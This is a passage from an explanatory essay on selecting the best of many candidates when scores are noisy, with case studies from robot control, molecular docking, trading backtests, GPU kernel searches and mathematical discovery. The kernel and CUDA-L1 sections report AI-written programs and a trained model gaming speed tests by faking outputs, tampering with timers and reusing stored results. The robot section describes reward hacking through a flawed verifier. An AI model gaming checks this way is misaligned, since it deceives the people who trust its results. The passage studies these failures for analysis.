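| Allen Institute 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

Without the stopping rule, accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 answers for all four models. This average does not show that selection was failing badly on some problems. The stopping rule mainly helped by reducing sampling by a fifth to a third with almost no loss of accuracy. On problems where accuracy declined as answers were added, it preserved between 48 and 77% of the peak accuracy, depending on the reward model, so it must often have stopped too late or not at all.

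The rule could also do harm by stopping a search that was about to recover. This can happen only when wrong answers have the higher mean and correct answers have the larger spread, which was true in only 1.4% of cases. Given the same budget, the rule did slightly worse than five variants of an earlier stopping rule at 32 to 64 answers per problem and better at larger budgets. At 1,024 answers per problem, it reached 33.9%, while the best variant reached 32.2%.

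### Robots that choose among simulated actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied selection in robot control in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence for five steps and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. A simulated robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

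The tests covered 60 household-style tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand. Khattar and colleagues ran each task ten times at each N of 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 and 75. They introduced three kinds of error into the verifier alone: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, and one that responded too strongly. Rescoring the chosen movements in the accurate simulator let them measure the overestimate directly.

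| Verifier | N | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Averaged over the three errors, selection achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Performance did not collapse overall. Position noise inflated the scores most. With 75 candidates, the chosen movements had an average predicted score of 0.190 but an accurate score of 0.020. On one task, placing a frying pan, the predicted score rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between 5 and 75 candidates, while the accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

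Results on some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. On the hardest tasks near people, when the arm was too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With more repetitions, the drop was similar, from 77% to 64%. However, Khattar and colleagues chose which groups to highlight after seeing the results, and another decline they highlighted was weaker when they repeated the experiment.

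The most worrying failures were unsafe movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. To isolate them, Khattar and colleagues took a saved set of decisions made under position noise, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining candidate with the best task score for each decision. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the number of unsafe choices from 95 to 161. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions could not have removed these unsafe choices.

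They also tried soft selection, which picks at random among the candidates but favours those with high scores. At its best setting, safe completion rose by 4.3 points with the arm too weak, 4.4 with the arm too strong and 1.3 with position noise. These gains are probably inflated, because each figure comes from 600 runs and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the best of four equally good settings would look about 2 points better than it is. With the arm too weak or too strong, soft selection also scored above the 49.8% that ordinary selection achieved with an accurate verifier. This may be partly luck and partly because a five-step score is an imperfect guide to finishing the task.

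### Why accuracy can fall when scores look light-tailed

In all these experiments, adding candidates sometimes made the winner worse, even though Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails. They attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between error and true value, which their optimistic theorem assumes is absent. However, they note that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

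The data from Yano and colleagues show one form of this dependence, in which errors are often larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. In the example with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, both error distributions are normal with a mean of zero. Accuracy with 10,000 candidates is 18%, far worse than picking an answer at random. If both standard deviations were 1.2, it would be about 97%.

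A probability plot of all the scores together would not show that most of the top-scoring answers are wrong. In this example, the largest of 10,000 scores would typically lie 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.8 for a normal distribution, so the tail would look lighter than normal.

The maximum scores in the programming and robot experiments have a similar effect. Only a wrong program can be overrated by passing every test, and only an unsafe movement can get a higher safety score than it deserves. These errors are bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but only bad candidates have upward errors.

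Detecting this problem requires scores for answers that people have marked as correct or wrong. Even then, it is hard to predict where accuracy will start to fall. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the estimated gap between the standard deviations in the example would be 0.4, give or take 0.12. That would put n* anywhere from about 6 to nearly 600.

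## Very large searches in drug discovery, trading and program writing

Chemists, traders and programmers run searches far larger than most best-of-n experiments, and some later check the winners against a measure close to their true value. The largest searches are in drug discovery, where computers now score billions of molecules at a time.

### Docking billions of molecules

A docking program estimates how well a molecule would fit into a pocket of a protein, and therefore how strongly it might bind there. The docking score is S. Most candidates are molecules that nobody has made yet but a supplier could make to order. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, report that the libraries of readily accessible molecules had grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion since 2016. To learn about V, chemists have some of the high scorers made, usually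 a few dozen or a few hundred, and test them in the laboratory.

Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They then drew random subsets of the results, 30 at each size from 100,000 to over a billion molecules, to see how the best scores improve as a library grows. Above a million molecules, the scores of the top 5,000 improved by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in library size. Scores with an exponential tail would improve this way, in proportion to ln n, but normally distributed scores would show a similar trend. With normal scores, the 2,500th-best would improve by 0.67 standard deviations between one and ten million molecules, and by 0.51 between 100 million and a billion. So for most of the leading molecules, the trend shows no sign of a heavy tail.

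The score of the single best molecule rose faster than this, and the gap widened in the larger libraries. Errors in the program's approximations seem to explain at least part of this, though a heavy tail could have the same effect. When Lyu and colleagues inspected the top-scoring molecules, they found some whose scores had been inflated by these errors. Some had strained shapes that a real molecule would rarely adopt. For others, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water, or had put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. In a run of 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogen atoms. Such artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000, which is less than 0.01% of the library.

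The arithmetic is the same as for the evaluator that breaks once in 10,000 candidates. In Lyu and colleagues' example, one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that outscores all the genuine candidates. A library of a million molecules contains 10 artefacts, so a laboratory that tests the top 100 wastes 10 of its tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, so the laboratory wastes all 100. In their simulations, artefacts took over the top ranks even when the artefacts' scores had an upper limit. The evidence therefore points to rare, specific faults in the scorer and does not require a heavy-tailed error distribution.

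These faults are hard to find in advance. Chemists usually test a docking set-up on known binders and decoys, which are similar molecules that probably don't bind. One control test for the 5HT2A receptor used 2,050 decoys. If artefacts occur once in 100,000 molecules, a set of that size has a 2% chance of containing one. The faults also differ between receptors, so fixing a fault for one receptor may not help with another.

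As one remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose choosing molecules from further down the ranking as well as from the very top. In a library of a billion, the best million molecules may have similar scores, so including lower-ranked ones reduces expected quality only slightly. They simulated taking 20 molecules from each of five bands of ranks, from the top 100 down to the top million. In the larger libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

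Another remedy is to rescore the top-scoring candidates with a method that has different faults. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. The second method flagged 39 of 128 very high-scoring, previously untested molecules as likely artefacts. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 51 of the other 89 did. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), the method had already flagged 268 molecules with known results from a search of 1.7 billion, and 262 of them were inactive. Across nine other targets, however, it would have rejected three potent molecules, each for a different target.

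Rescoring is less effective against ordinary errors. *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens* (2025) compared methods ranging from simple formulas to machine learning and quantum mechanics, and none could reliably separate binders from inactive molecules across all the assays. The two results are compatible because a different scorer can expose a molecule that scores well only because of a fault in one program, even if neither scorer is good at ranking the many molecules with moderate errors.

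### Laboratory tests of larger libraries

Larger libraries can still be useful despite the artefacts at the top of the list, because they also contain more good molecules. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a search of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC with an earlier search of 99 million. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, extended the comparison to 13.2 billion. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, searched for molecules that bind to the CB2 receptor.

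A molecule is a hit in the table if its inhibition constant is at most 400 micromolar for AmpC or 15 micromolar for CB2. A lower constant means stronger binding. The hit counts for the two smaller AmpC libraries come from *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the 2025 paper.

| Target | Molecules in library | Molecules tested | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC | 99 million | 44 | 5 (11%) |
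| AmpC | 1.7 billion | 1,296 | 290 (22%) |
| AmpC | 13.2 billion | 241 | 106 (44%) |
| CB2 | 7 million | 34 | 6 (18%) |
| CB2 | 2.6 billion | 290 | 49 (17%) |

The AmpC hit rate doubles at each step, but chance could explain the first doubling, because five hits among 44 molecules are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 4 to 25%. In the 2025 paper, hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests. The second doubling is based on enough tests, but the chemists chose the molecules differently. The 241 all came from roughly the top one in 250,000, while the 1,296 came from anywhere in the top 1%.

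For a fairer comparison, Mailhot and colleagues also looked at 187 high-scoring molecules from each of the two larger searches. The group from the 13.2-billion library contained 27 inhibitors with inhibition constants below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 in the group from the 1.7-billion library. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The strongest inhibitor in the first group had a constant of 0.22 micromolar, compared with 0.86 in the second. Scores were still a rough guide to which molecule was best. The 1.7-billion search also found a stronger inhibitor, with a constant of 0.46 micromolar, but it ranked 391st by score among the molecules tested.

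For CB2, the hit rate did not change, but the hits bound more strongly. The best molecule from the library of 2.6 billion bound over 14 times as strongly as the best from the library of 7 million. Rachman and colleagues caution that 34 tests are too few for a firm comparison. They also docked the two libraries against different shapes of the receptor, one active and one inactive, so library size was not the only difference.

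The AmpC docking scores remained informative among high-scoring molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reanalysed 1,293 high-ranking molecules with laboratory results, of which 247 were inhibitors. A randomly chosen inhibitor had a better docking score than a randomly chosen inactive molecule 76.5% of the time. On the same molecules, the figure was 68.1% for Boltz-2 and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3, two AI models that predict how proteins and molecules fit together. None of the three methods was much use for predicting an inhibitor's strength.

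Being more selective eventually stops helping. Based on earlier searches against three targets, Mailhot and colleagues put the highest hit rate at a cut-off of around the top one in 100,000. In their experience, artefacts start to appear beyond the top one in a million, which is the top 13,200 molecules in a library of 13.2 billion. A laboratory that tested only the 241 highest scorers would therefore be choosing entirely from the range where artefacts appear.

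The actual searches avoided the problem by filtering. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so Mailhot and colleagues docked only the 360 million in the library with that charge. They then applied further filters and chose molecules by hand. Negatively charged molecules made up over 96% of the top-scoring group from the earlier search of 1.7 billion molecules, and most of the rest were artefacts. The laboratory results therefore support combining larger libraries with expert filtering, but provide little evidence about what would happen if chemists took the top-scoring molecules without filtering.

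### Trading rules that look good on past prices

Investors often test a trading rule with a backtest, which simulates how the rule would have performed on past prices. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Investors want a rule whose Sharpe ratio will be high in the future. Computers already let analysts backtest millions or even billions of strategies by 2014, when Bailey and López de Prado's *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* proposed a correction for the number of strategies tried.

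Their correction starts from the best result to expect from N independent strategies that are all worthless. In units of the standard deviation of the backtest scores, this is approximately

(1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e)),

where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal draw falls with probability p. This is an approximation to m_N that comes from the Gumbel limit. Call the two values of Z⁻¹ a and b, so that the formula becomes a + γ·(b − a). One draw in N exceeds a. The chance of exceeding b is smaller by a factor of e, so b − a is the distance over which the tail shrinks by that factor. For exponential errors with a mean of 1, a is ln N and b − a is 1, which gives the ln N + 0.577 derived earlier.

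With 100 worthless strategies, a is 2.33 and b is 2.68, so the best one should score about 2.53 standard deviations above zero. The exact value is 2.51. The formula gives 3.26 for a thousand strategies and 4.87 for a million.

An investor can convert these figures into Sharpe ratios by multiplying them by the standard deviation of the scores. For worthless strategies and one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of 100 would show a ratio of about 2.5. With ten years of data, the standard deviation falls to 0.32, so the best of 100 would show 0.8 and the best of a million would show 1.5.

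In practice, people estimate the standard deviation from the strategies they have tried. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a worked example in code, multiplies the formula by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The result is a useful warning level, but it doesn't measure the overestimate, because real differences in quality also increase that standard deviation. The investor has to estimate the sampling error separately, as the company did with its scripts.

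Counting the trials is also difficult. The formula assumes that the N strategies are independent, but a thousand variants of one rule tend to succeed and fail together, so they count as far fewer independent trials. Bailey and López de Prado also point out that researchers and investors tend to report only positive results. Someone who reads about one successful backtest usually can't tell how many others came before it.

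The effect on later performance is called backtest overfitting, and *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) examines it. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known test with real strategies. It compared the backtests of 888 strategies developed by users of Quantopian, an online trading platform, with at least six months of each strategy's later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.16. If both quantities were normally distributed, the strategy with the best backtest would later perform at most half a standard deviation better than the average one.

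This probably understates how well backtests measure true quality, because six months of returns are also a noisy measure. A Sharpe ratio from half a year of data has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is probably larger than the real differences between most strategies. Wiecki and colleagues also found a larger gap between backtest and later performance for strategies that developers had backtested more often. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, which noise in the later returns would not produce by itself.

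Ordinary sampling noise is enough to make the best of many worthless strategies look good, and none of these results requires heavy-tailed errors. Financial returns do have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and the method of Bailey and López de Prado also adjusts for this. Sampling noise is unusually hard to remove in trading. The company in the earlier example can repeat its trial on 600 new customers whenever it likes, but rerunning a backtest uses the same past prices and reproduces the same error. An investor who wants independent data has to wait for new prices.

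### Programs that win by exploiting the test

Training and running AI models depends on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics processors (GPUs). Faster kernels save a lot of computing time, so several research groups have language models write many versions and keep the fastest one that passes a correctness test. Each version's score is its speedup over a standard version. Its true value is the speedup that remains when it must give correct results on every valid input.

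In early 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released such a system, the AI CUDA Engineer, along with an archive of its programs. Robert Lange and colleagues at the company later documented how this kind of search had gone wrong. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), some programs passed all the checks of the benchmark, KernelBench, and achieved fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. They relied on peculiarities of the test, for example by returning fixed outputs for particular inputs or by skipping operations that made no difference in the benchmark's tasks. They could fail without warning on other inputs of the same kind.

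Anyone using such an archive has to look beyond the top-ranked program. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this to compare a newer system with Sakana AI's. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest program listed as correct and had an automated reviewer check it for exploits. If the reviewer rejected it, they moved on to the next fastest, until one passed or none remained.

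In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automated checks rejected 589 submissions by AI agents for using exploits. These were 14.5% of the total, which implies about 4,060 submissions. Of the rejected programs, 259 calculated with less precision than the task required. Most of the others interfered with the timing, moved work to where the timer didn't measure it, or reused results they had stored during the correctness test.

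At these rates, even a small search can go wrong. Lower precision may bring only a moderate speedup, but the other exploits account for 8% of submissions, and some can make a program appear almost arbitrarily fast. If each of ten independent candidates had an 8% chance of containing one of the other exploits, there would be a 57% chance that at least one candidate did. The docking artefacts in Lyu and colleagues' example are about 8,000 times rarer than these exploits.

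A speedup is also a ratio with the measured time as its denominator, so its errors could be heavy-tailed. But the researchers traced the extreme scores to specific flaws, so explaining them didn't require estimating a tail index. Repairing the timer or testing on more inputs removes these errors.

### Searches that learn to find the flaw

The calculation for ten candidates assumed independent draws, but most of these systems use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Later candidates are therefore more likely to share whatever raised earlier scores, whether a better algorithm or a flaw in the test.

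Suppose an exploit requires three changes to a program, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a new version. If every candidate is an independent draw, about one in a million has all three. But if each change raises the score a little, a system that always builds on its best program so far needs about 100 attempts per change, or 300 in total. After that, every new version starts from a program that already contains the exploit. The formulas for the best of n independent candidates can therefore greatly overestimate how many attempts it takes for an exploit to appear. Genuine improvements accumulate in the same way, which is why people use such systems.

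*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned to exploit its speed measurement during training. The training used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more outputs like those that earned high rewards, and the reward was the measured speedup. Early in training, the model learned to write programs that misled the timer, stored earlier results, or reduced the size of the task. These programs measured as faster but were no better. Such training changes the generator, so exploits become more common among its later outputs, whereas a search that selects one bad program leaves the generator unchanged.

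### Mathematical searches with exact scores

Large searches work best when the score measures the goal almost exactly. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, language models repeatedly rewrite a program to increase its score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the procedure with a simple geometric task. The program proposes the centres of circles, and an evaluator rejects invalid proposals and scores the rest by the largest radius the circles can have. If the evaluator works correctly, the score is exactly what the mathematician wants to maximize. The error X is then zero for every candidate, so there is no overestimate however many programs the system tries.

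In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which ask for an object with some measurable property. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, including bounds for a version of the Kakeya problem over finite fields. An earlier system, FunSearch, had found larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than any previously known.

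Georgiev and colleagues report that even here the search sometimes passed loose checks without solving the problem, for instance when an evaluator tested a condition only at sample points although it had to hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative can then dip below zero between the points and still receive a full score. Mathematicians can often rule out such errors completely by using exact arithmetic or checking the final construction by another method. Chemists can't do the same for a docking score, because no practical calculation predicts binding exactly.

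Scoring every test case correctly may also not be enough, because many problems require a construction that works for every size and the evaluator can test only a limited number of sizes. *Evolving Local Corrections* therefore treats a high-scoring program as a source of conjectures and leaves people to prove that its pattern holds beyond the cases tested.

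## How many candidates to generate when each costs almost nothing

The best number of candidates, n, is reached when generating one more would add no more to the winner's expected true value than its cost, c. How far n should grow as c approaches zero depends on the distribution of true values, how the scorer fails, and who pays for the scoring.

### Setting the marginal gain equal to the cost

Suppose at first that scores are accurate, so the winner is truly the best candidate, and that true values have an exponential upper tail of scale b. Each step of size b then cuts the remaining probability by a factor of e. The expected best of n candidates grows like b·ln n, and one more candidate adds about b/n. Setting b/n equal to c gives

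n* = b/c.

If each percentage point of success rate is worth $10,000 to the company and b is 2 points, then b is worth $20,000. At $20 per script the company should generate 1,000 scripts, and at $2 it should generate 10,000. It spends $20,000 either way, because n* times c always equals b, but the tenfold larger search finds a script that is better by b·ln 10, or 4.6 points.

Firms face the same choice in concept testing, when they try several designs for a new product before developing one. In models based on extreme-value theory, cheaper tests can raise or lower total spending, depending on the tail of the profit distribution, and the constant budget is a special case. The table compares three distributions of true value, each with a standard deviation of 1, and gives costs in the same units.

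| Cost of one candidate | Normal: best n (total cost) | Exponential: best n (total cost) | Power law, α = 3: best n (total cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 (0.4) | 100 (1) | 380 (3.8) |
| 0.001 | 320 (0.3) | 1,000 (1) | 12,000 (12) |
| 0.0001 | 2,700 (0.3) | 10,000 (1) | 380,000 (38) |

For the power law, the expected best grows like A·n^(1/α), where A is a constant. One more candidate adds (A/α)·n^(1/α − 1), so

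n* = (A/(αc))^(α/(α − 1)).

With α = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the best n by about 32. Someone searching for a rare, enormous success should therefore spend much more in total as candidates get cheaper. If true values are normally distributed, total spending should fall slightly. If they are spread evenly below a ceiling, a tenfold fall in cost raises the best n only about threefold.

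The true values of the company's scripts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, worth $20,000. If its scores are accurate, the company should generate about 320 scripts at $20 each, for a total cost of $6,300. Normally distributed scoring errors multiply the winner's expected true value by √r, where r is the reliability of the scores, and the marginal gain from each extra script shrinks by the same factor. At a reliability of 0.5, the best number to generate falls to about 230.

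### Candidates that cost nothing

As c falls to zero, the best n grows without limit in all these cases, including the one with normal errors. Rare failures of the scorer change this. If one candidate in 10,000 breaks the evaluator, as in the earlier example, the winner's true value peaks at about 900 candidates even when they are free:

| Cost of one candidate | Best n with normal errors only | Best n if one in 10,000 breaks the evaluator |
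|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 230 | 195 |
| 0.0001 | 1,900 | 650 |
| 0 | no limit | 900 |

Each extra candidate has a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping out the whole gain from the search. With 900 candidates that gain is about 2.3 standard deviations, so the risk lowers the expected gain by 0.00023 standard deviations per candidate, which is worth about $4.50 to the company. Because this expected loss remains even when candidates are free, cutting their price from $2 each to nothing makes little difference to how many are worth generating.

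When candidates are free, the best number to generate is about 130 if one in a thousand breaks the evaluator, and about 53,000 if one in a million does. Both are far below the number at which the chooser should expect one failure, which is 1,000 in the first case and one million in the second. If 3,000 scripts have been scored without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand (at 95% confidence), so the best number could be as low as 130.

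Free candidates can also do harm when a loop selects repeatedly, even if the scorer works correctly. This happened with the rewritten instructions, which were all slightly worse than the one they replaced.

### Dividing a fixed number of measurements

AI has made candidates cheap, but it has often done much less for their evaluation. The company can have a thousand scripts within minutes, while each trial uses up real customers. Suppose it has 60,000 customers available for trials and divides them into 1,000 batches of 60. A script's score from one batch has an error variance ten times as large as the variance of true values. In units where σ_V = 1, each measurement therefore has a noise variance of 10, and averaging k measurements reduces it to 10/k. With n scripts, k is 1,000/n, and the winner's expected true value is

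m_n / √(1 + 10/k).

| Scripts | Measurements of each | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.75 | 0.98 | 9.77 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Of all the splits, testing every script once gives the winner the highest measured success rate (81.5%) but the lowest actual rate (62.0%). With 50 scripts, the winner's measured rate is 65.5% and its actual rate is 63.7%. The best split is close to 50 scripts, but any number from 30 to 100 achieves at least 96% of the maximum.

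Free generation has only a limited effect on how many scripts the company should test. Suppose people wrote the scripts, and each script cost as much as 50 measurements. With a budget worth 1,000 measurements, the company would do best to measure 12 scripts 33 times each, and the winner would be worth 1.43. If a model writes the scripts for free, the company could generate a million, but it does best to test 50, about four times as many. The winner is then worth 1.84.

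A larger testing budget should go toward both more scripts and more accurate scores. With 10,000 measurements instead of 1,000, the best plan is to measure about 290 scripts 35 times each, and the winner is worth 2.5.

These results assume that repeating a measurement removes the error. If each script also has an error that stays the same in every measurement, with a variance of 1, equal to that of the true values, the best plan for the original budget shifts to about 85 scripts with 12 measurements each. The winner's true value then falls to 1.45.

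### When testing many ideas thinly is right

The example with 1,000 measurements favours fairly careful testing because its true values are normally distributed, so the best script is only moderately better than the next few. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue for less careful testing when the true values of ideas are heavy-tailed. The firm in their model has a fixed number of users to divide among tests of different ideas. It can adopt every idea that looks good enough, whereas the company in the example chooses only one script.

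An early draft, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, explains the result with a rough argument. Suppose each test has u users, so its standard error is proportional to 1/√u. The firm adopts only ideas that score at least 5 standard errors above the mean. It then catches almost every idea whose true effect is more than 7 standard errors above it. If true effects have a power-law tail with index α, effects above a level t have a probability proportional to t^(−α) and a typical size proportional to t. Together they contribute value proportional to t^(−(α − 1)). Replacing t with 7 standard errors gives

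value per idea ∝ u^((α − 1)/2).

If a firm divides N users equally among I ideas, the total value is proportional to I·(N/I)^((α − 1)/2), which rises with I if α is below 3 and falls if α is above 3. When α is below 3, most of the value lies in a few ideas so good that even a crude test reveals them. When α is above 3, a small test rarely provides enough evidence for the firm to abandon the status quo, so the firm should concentrate its users on fewer ideas.

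The same logic applies when only one candidate can be chosen. Suppose the budget is still 1,000 measurements with a noise variance of 10, but true values follow a power law with α = 1.3 that starts at 1. The best of 1,000 candidates is then typically worth about 270, while the largest of 1,000 measurement errors is only about 10, so measuring each candidate once is enough to find the best one or one close to it in value. The best of 50 candidates is typically worth only about 27, so generating 50 and measuring each 20 times typically gives a much worse result, even if the best of them is identified correctly.

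To find out which case applies in practice, Azevedo and colleagues used tests from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The draft describes a sample of about 1,500 tests, averaging 19 million users and 11 days each. The main measure was the success rate, the share of queries for which users found what they were looking for. Most ideas barely changed it. The measured changes had a standard deviation of 0.063%, against an average standard error of 0.029%, but the largest was 1.5%. After allowing for normally distributed measurement error, they estimated a tail index of 1.15 for the true effects. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a later estimate of 1.31 and cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too.

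Both estimates are far below 3. In the draft's calculation, running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would raise the expected gain by 18.5%. The rough formula above gives 18.4% for α = 1.15. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the increase is 17.05%, and the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains.

These results should be applied with care to AI-generated candidates. A few enormous measured effects could come from heavy-tailed true values, which favour a wide, thin search, or from heavy-tailed errors, which can make such a search useless. Azevedo and colleagues point out that a few faulty tests with large false effects could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the true effects were heavy-tailed. To reduce this risk, they discarded any test whose data showed signs of a fault, such as unequal numbers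 of users in groups that should have matched. They modelled the remaining error as normal, which is reasonable with millions of users per test but would be much less reasonable for a reward model's score of a single text.

The best test size also depends on the measure. Bing's engineers consider two long-run measures of user engagement more important than the success rate, but these are so hard to move that most decisions rest on short-run measures such as the success rate. The estimated tail indexes for the long-run measures were 3.8 and 4.0, which would favour large tests. The case for thin testing at Bing is therefore strong for the success rate but weak for the measures the engineers care about most. The draft also warns against extending its results to smaller or newer products. The company's scripts are clearly a different case, since no script can solve more than 100% of problems.

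Adopting a candidate usually costs something, even if generating it was free. With the 2019 estimates and a typical Bing test, a firm with no adoption costs should accept any idea that scores at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, because most ideas with modest scores were lucky.

### How many candidates are really different

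Every formula so far counts independent candidates, but a model that writes 1,000 ideas may repeat itself. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) tested this by having a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each topic. It compared ideas using cosine similarity, a standard measure of closeness in meaning, and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against an earlier one. Only 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

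Even less severe repetition limits the number of different candidates. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) generated product ideas for American college students and estimated that the model could produce about 3,700 different ideas from a basic prompt. Repeats made up 13.8% of the ideas generated. A prompt that made the model list ideas, check that they were different and bold, and then revise them raised the pool to about 4,700 and cut repeats to 11.7%, but its advantage over the basic prompt disappeared after 750 to 800 ideas. If the 3,700 ideas were all equally likely, 10,000 outputs would contain about 3,450 of them. The expected best of 3,700 normal draws is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Even a million outputs from the basic prompt could not raise the expected best above this, although the formula for a million independent candidates gives 4.86.

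The harm from duplicates depends on the kind of error. Suppose 4,000 outputs contain 200 ideas with 20 copies each, and σ_V and σ_X are both 1. If the scorer gives every copy of an idea the same score, the copies add nothing. The winner's expected true value is 1.94, compared with 2.56 for 4,000 different ideas. Its expected overestimate is also 1.94, so correcting the winning score as if there were 4,000 different ideas would subtract too much.

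If every copy instead gets its own independent trial, the copies work as repeated measurements. Averaging each idea's 20 scores would select a winner worth 2.68, which is better than testing 4,000 different ideas once each, but this requires someone to recognize the copies. Taking the single highest score would select a winner worth about 2.4, and its score would overstate that value by about 2.5.

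Distinct ideas can also be too similar. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared groups of ten people with groups of ten participants simulated by a language model with its default settings. The average distance in meaning between ideas was 2.39 for people and 1.55 for the model. If quality varied in proportion to meaning, which it need not, and both groups had the same average quality, the best of 1,000 model ideas would be only about as good as the best of 35 human ones.

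Prompts can recover some of the lost variety. In the same experiments, giving the simulated participants the personas of ordinary people made their ideas much more varied, and worked better than giving them the personas of creative people. Models also repeat themselves when their earlier ideas no longer fit in the context window. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used an early version of GPT-4 that could fit only about 80 ideas, so the researchers had the model summarize its earlier ideas and gave it the summaries before each new batch. Newer models have much larger context windows, which should reduce this problem but won't by themselves widen the range of ideas that a prompt produces.

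A chooser who wants several good ideas can also select for variety. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) found that generating research ideas and reranking them produced no strong, distinct ideas. Improving all of the ideas worked fairly well but wasted effort on duplicates. Choosing a subset with a rule that favors ideas unlike those already chosen, then improving only that subset, gave the lowest duplicate rate and the highest yield of strong, distinct ideas.

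### Evaluation as the scarce resource

If evaluation limits the value of easily generated candidates, people who use AI to generate ideas should accumulate untested ones. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of this time back into research.

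*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall cautions that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

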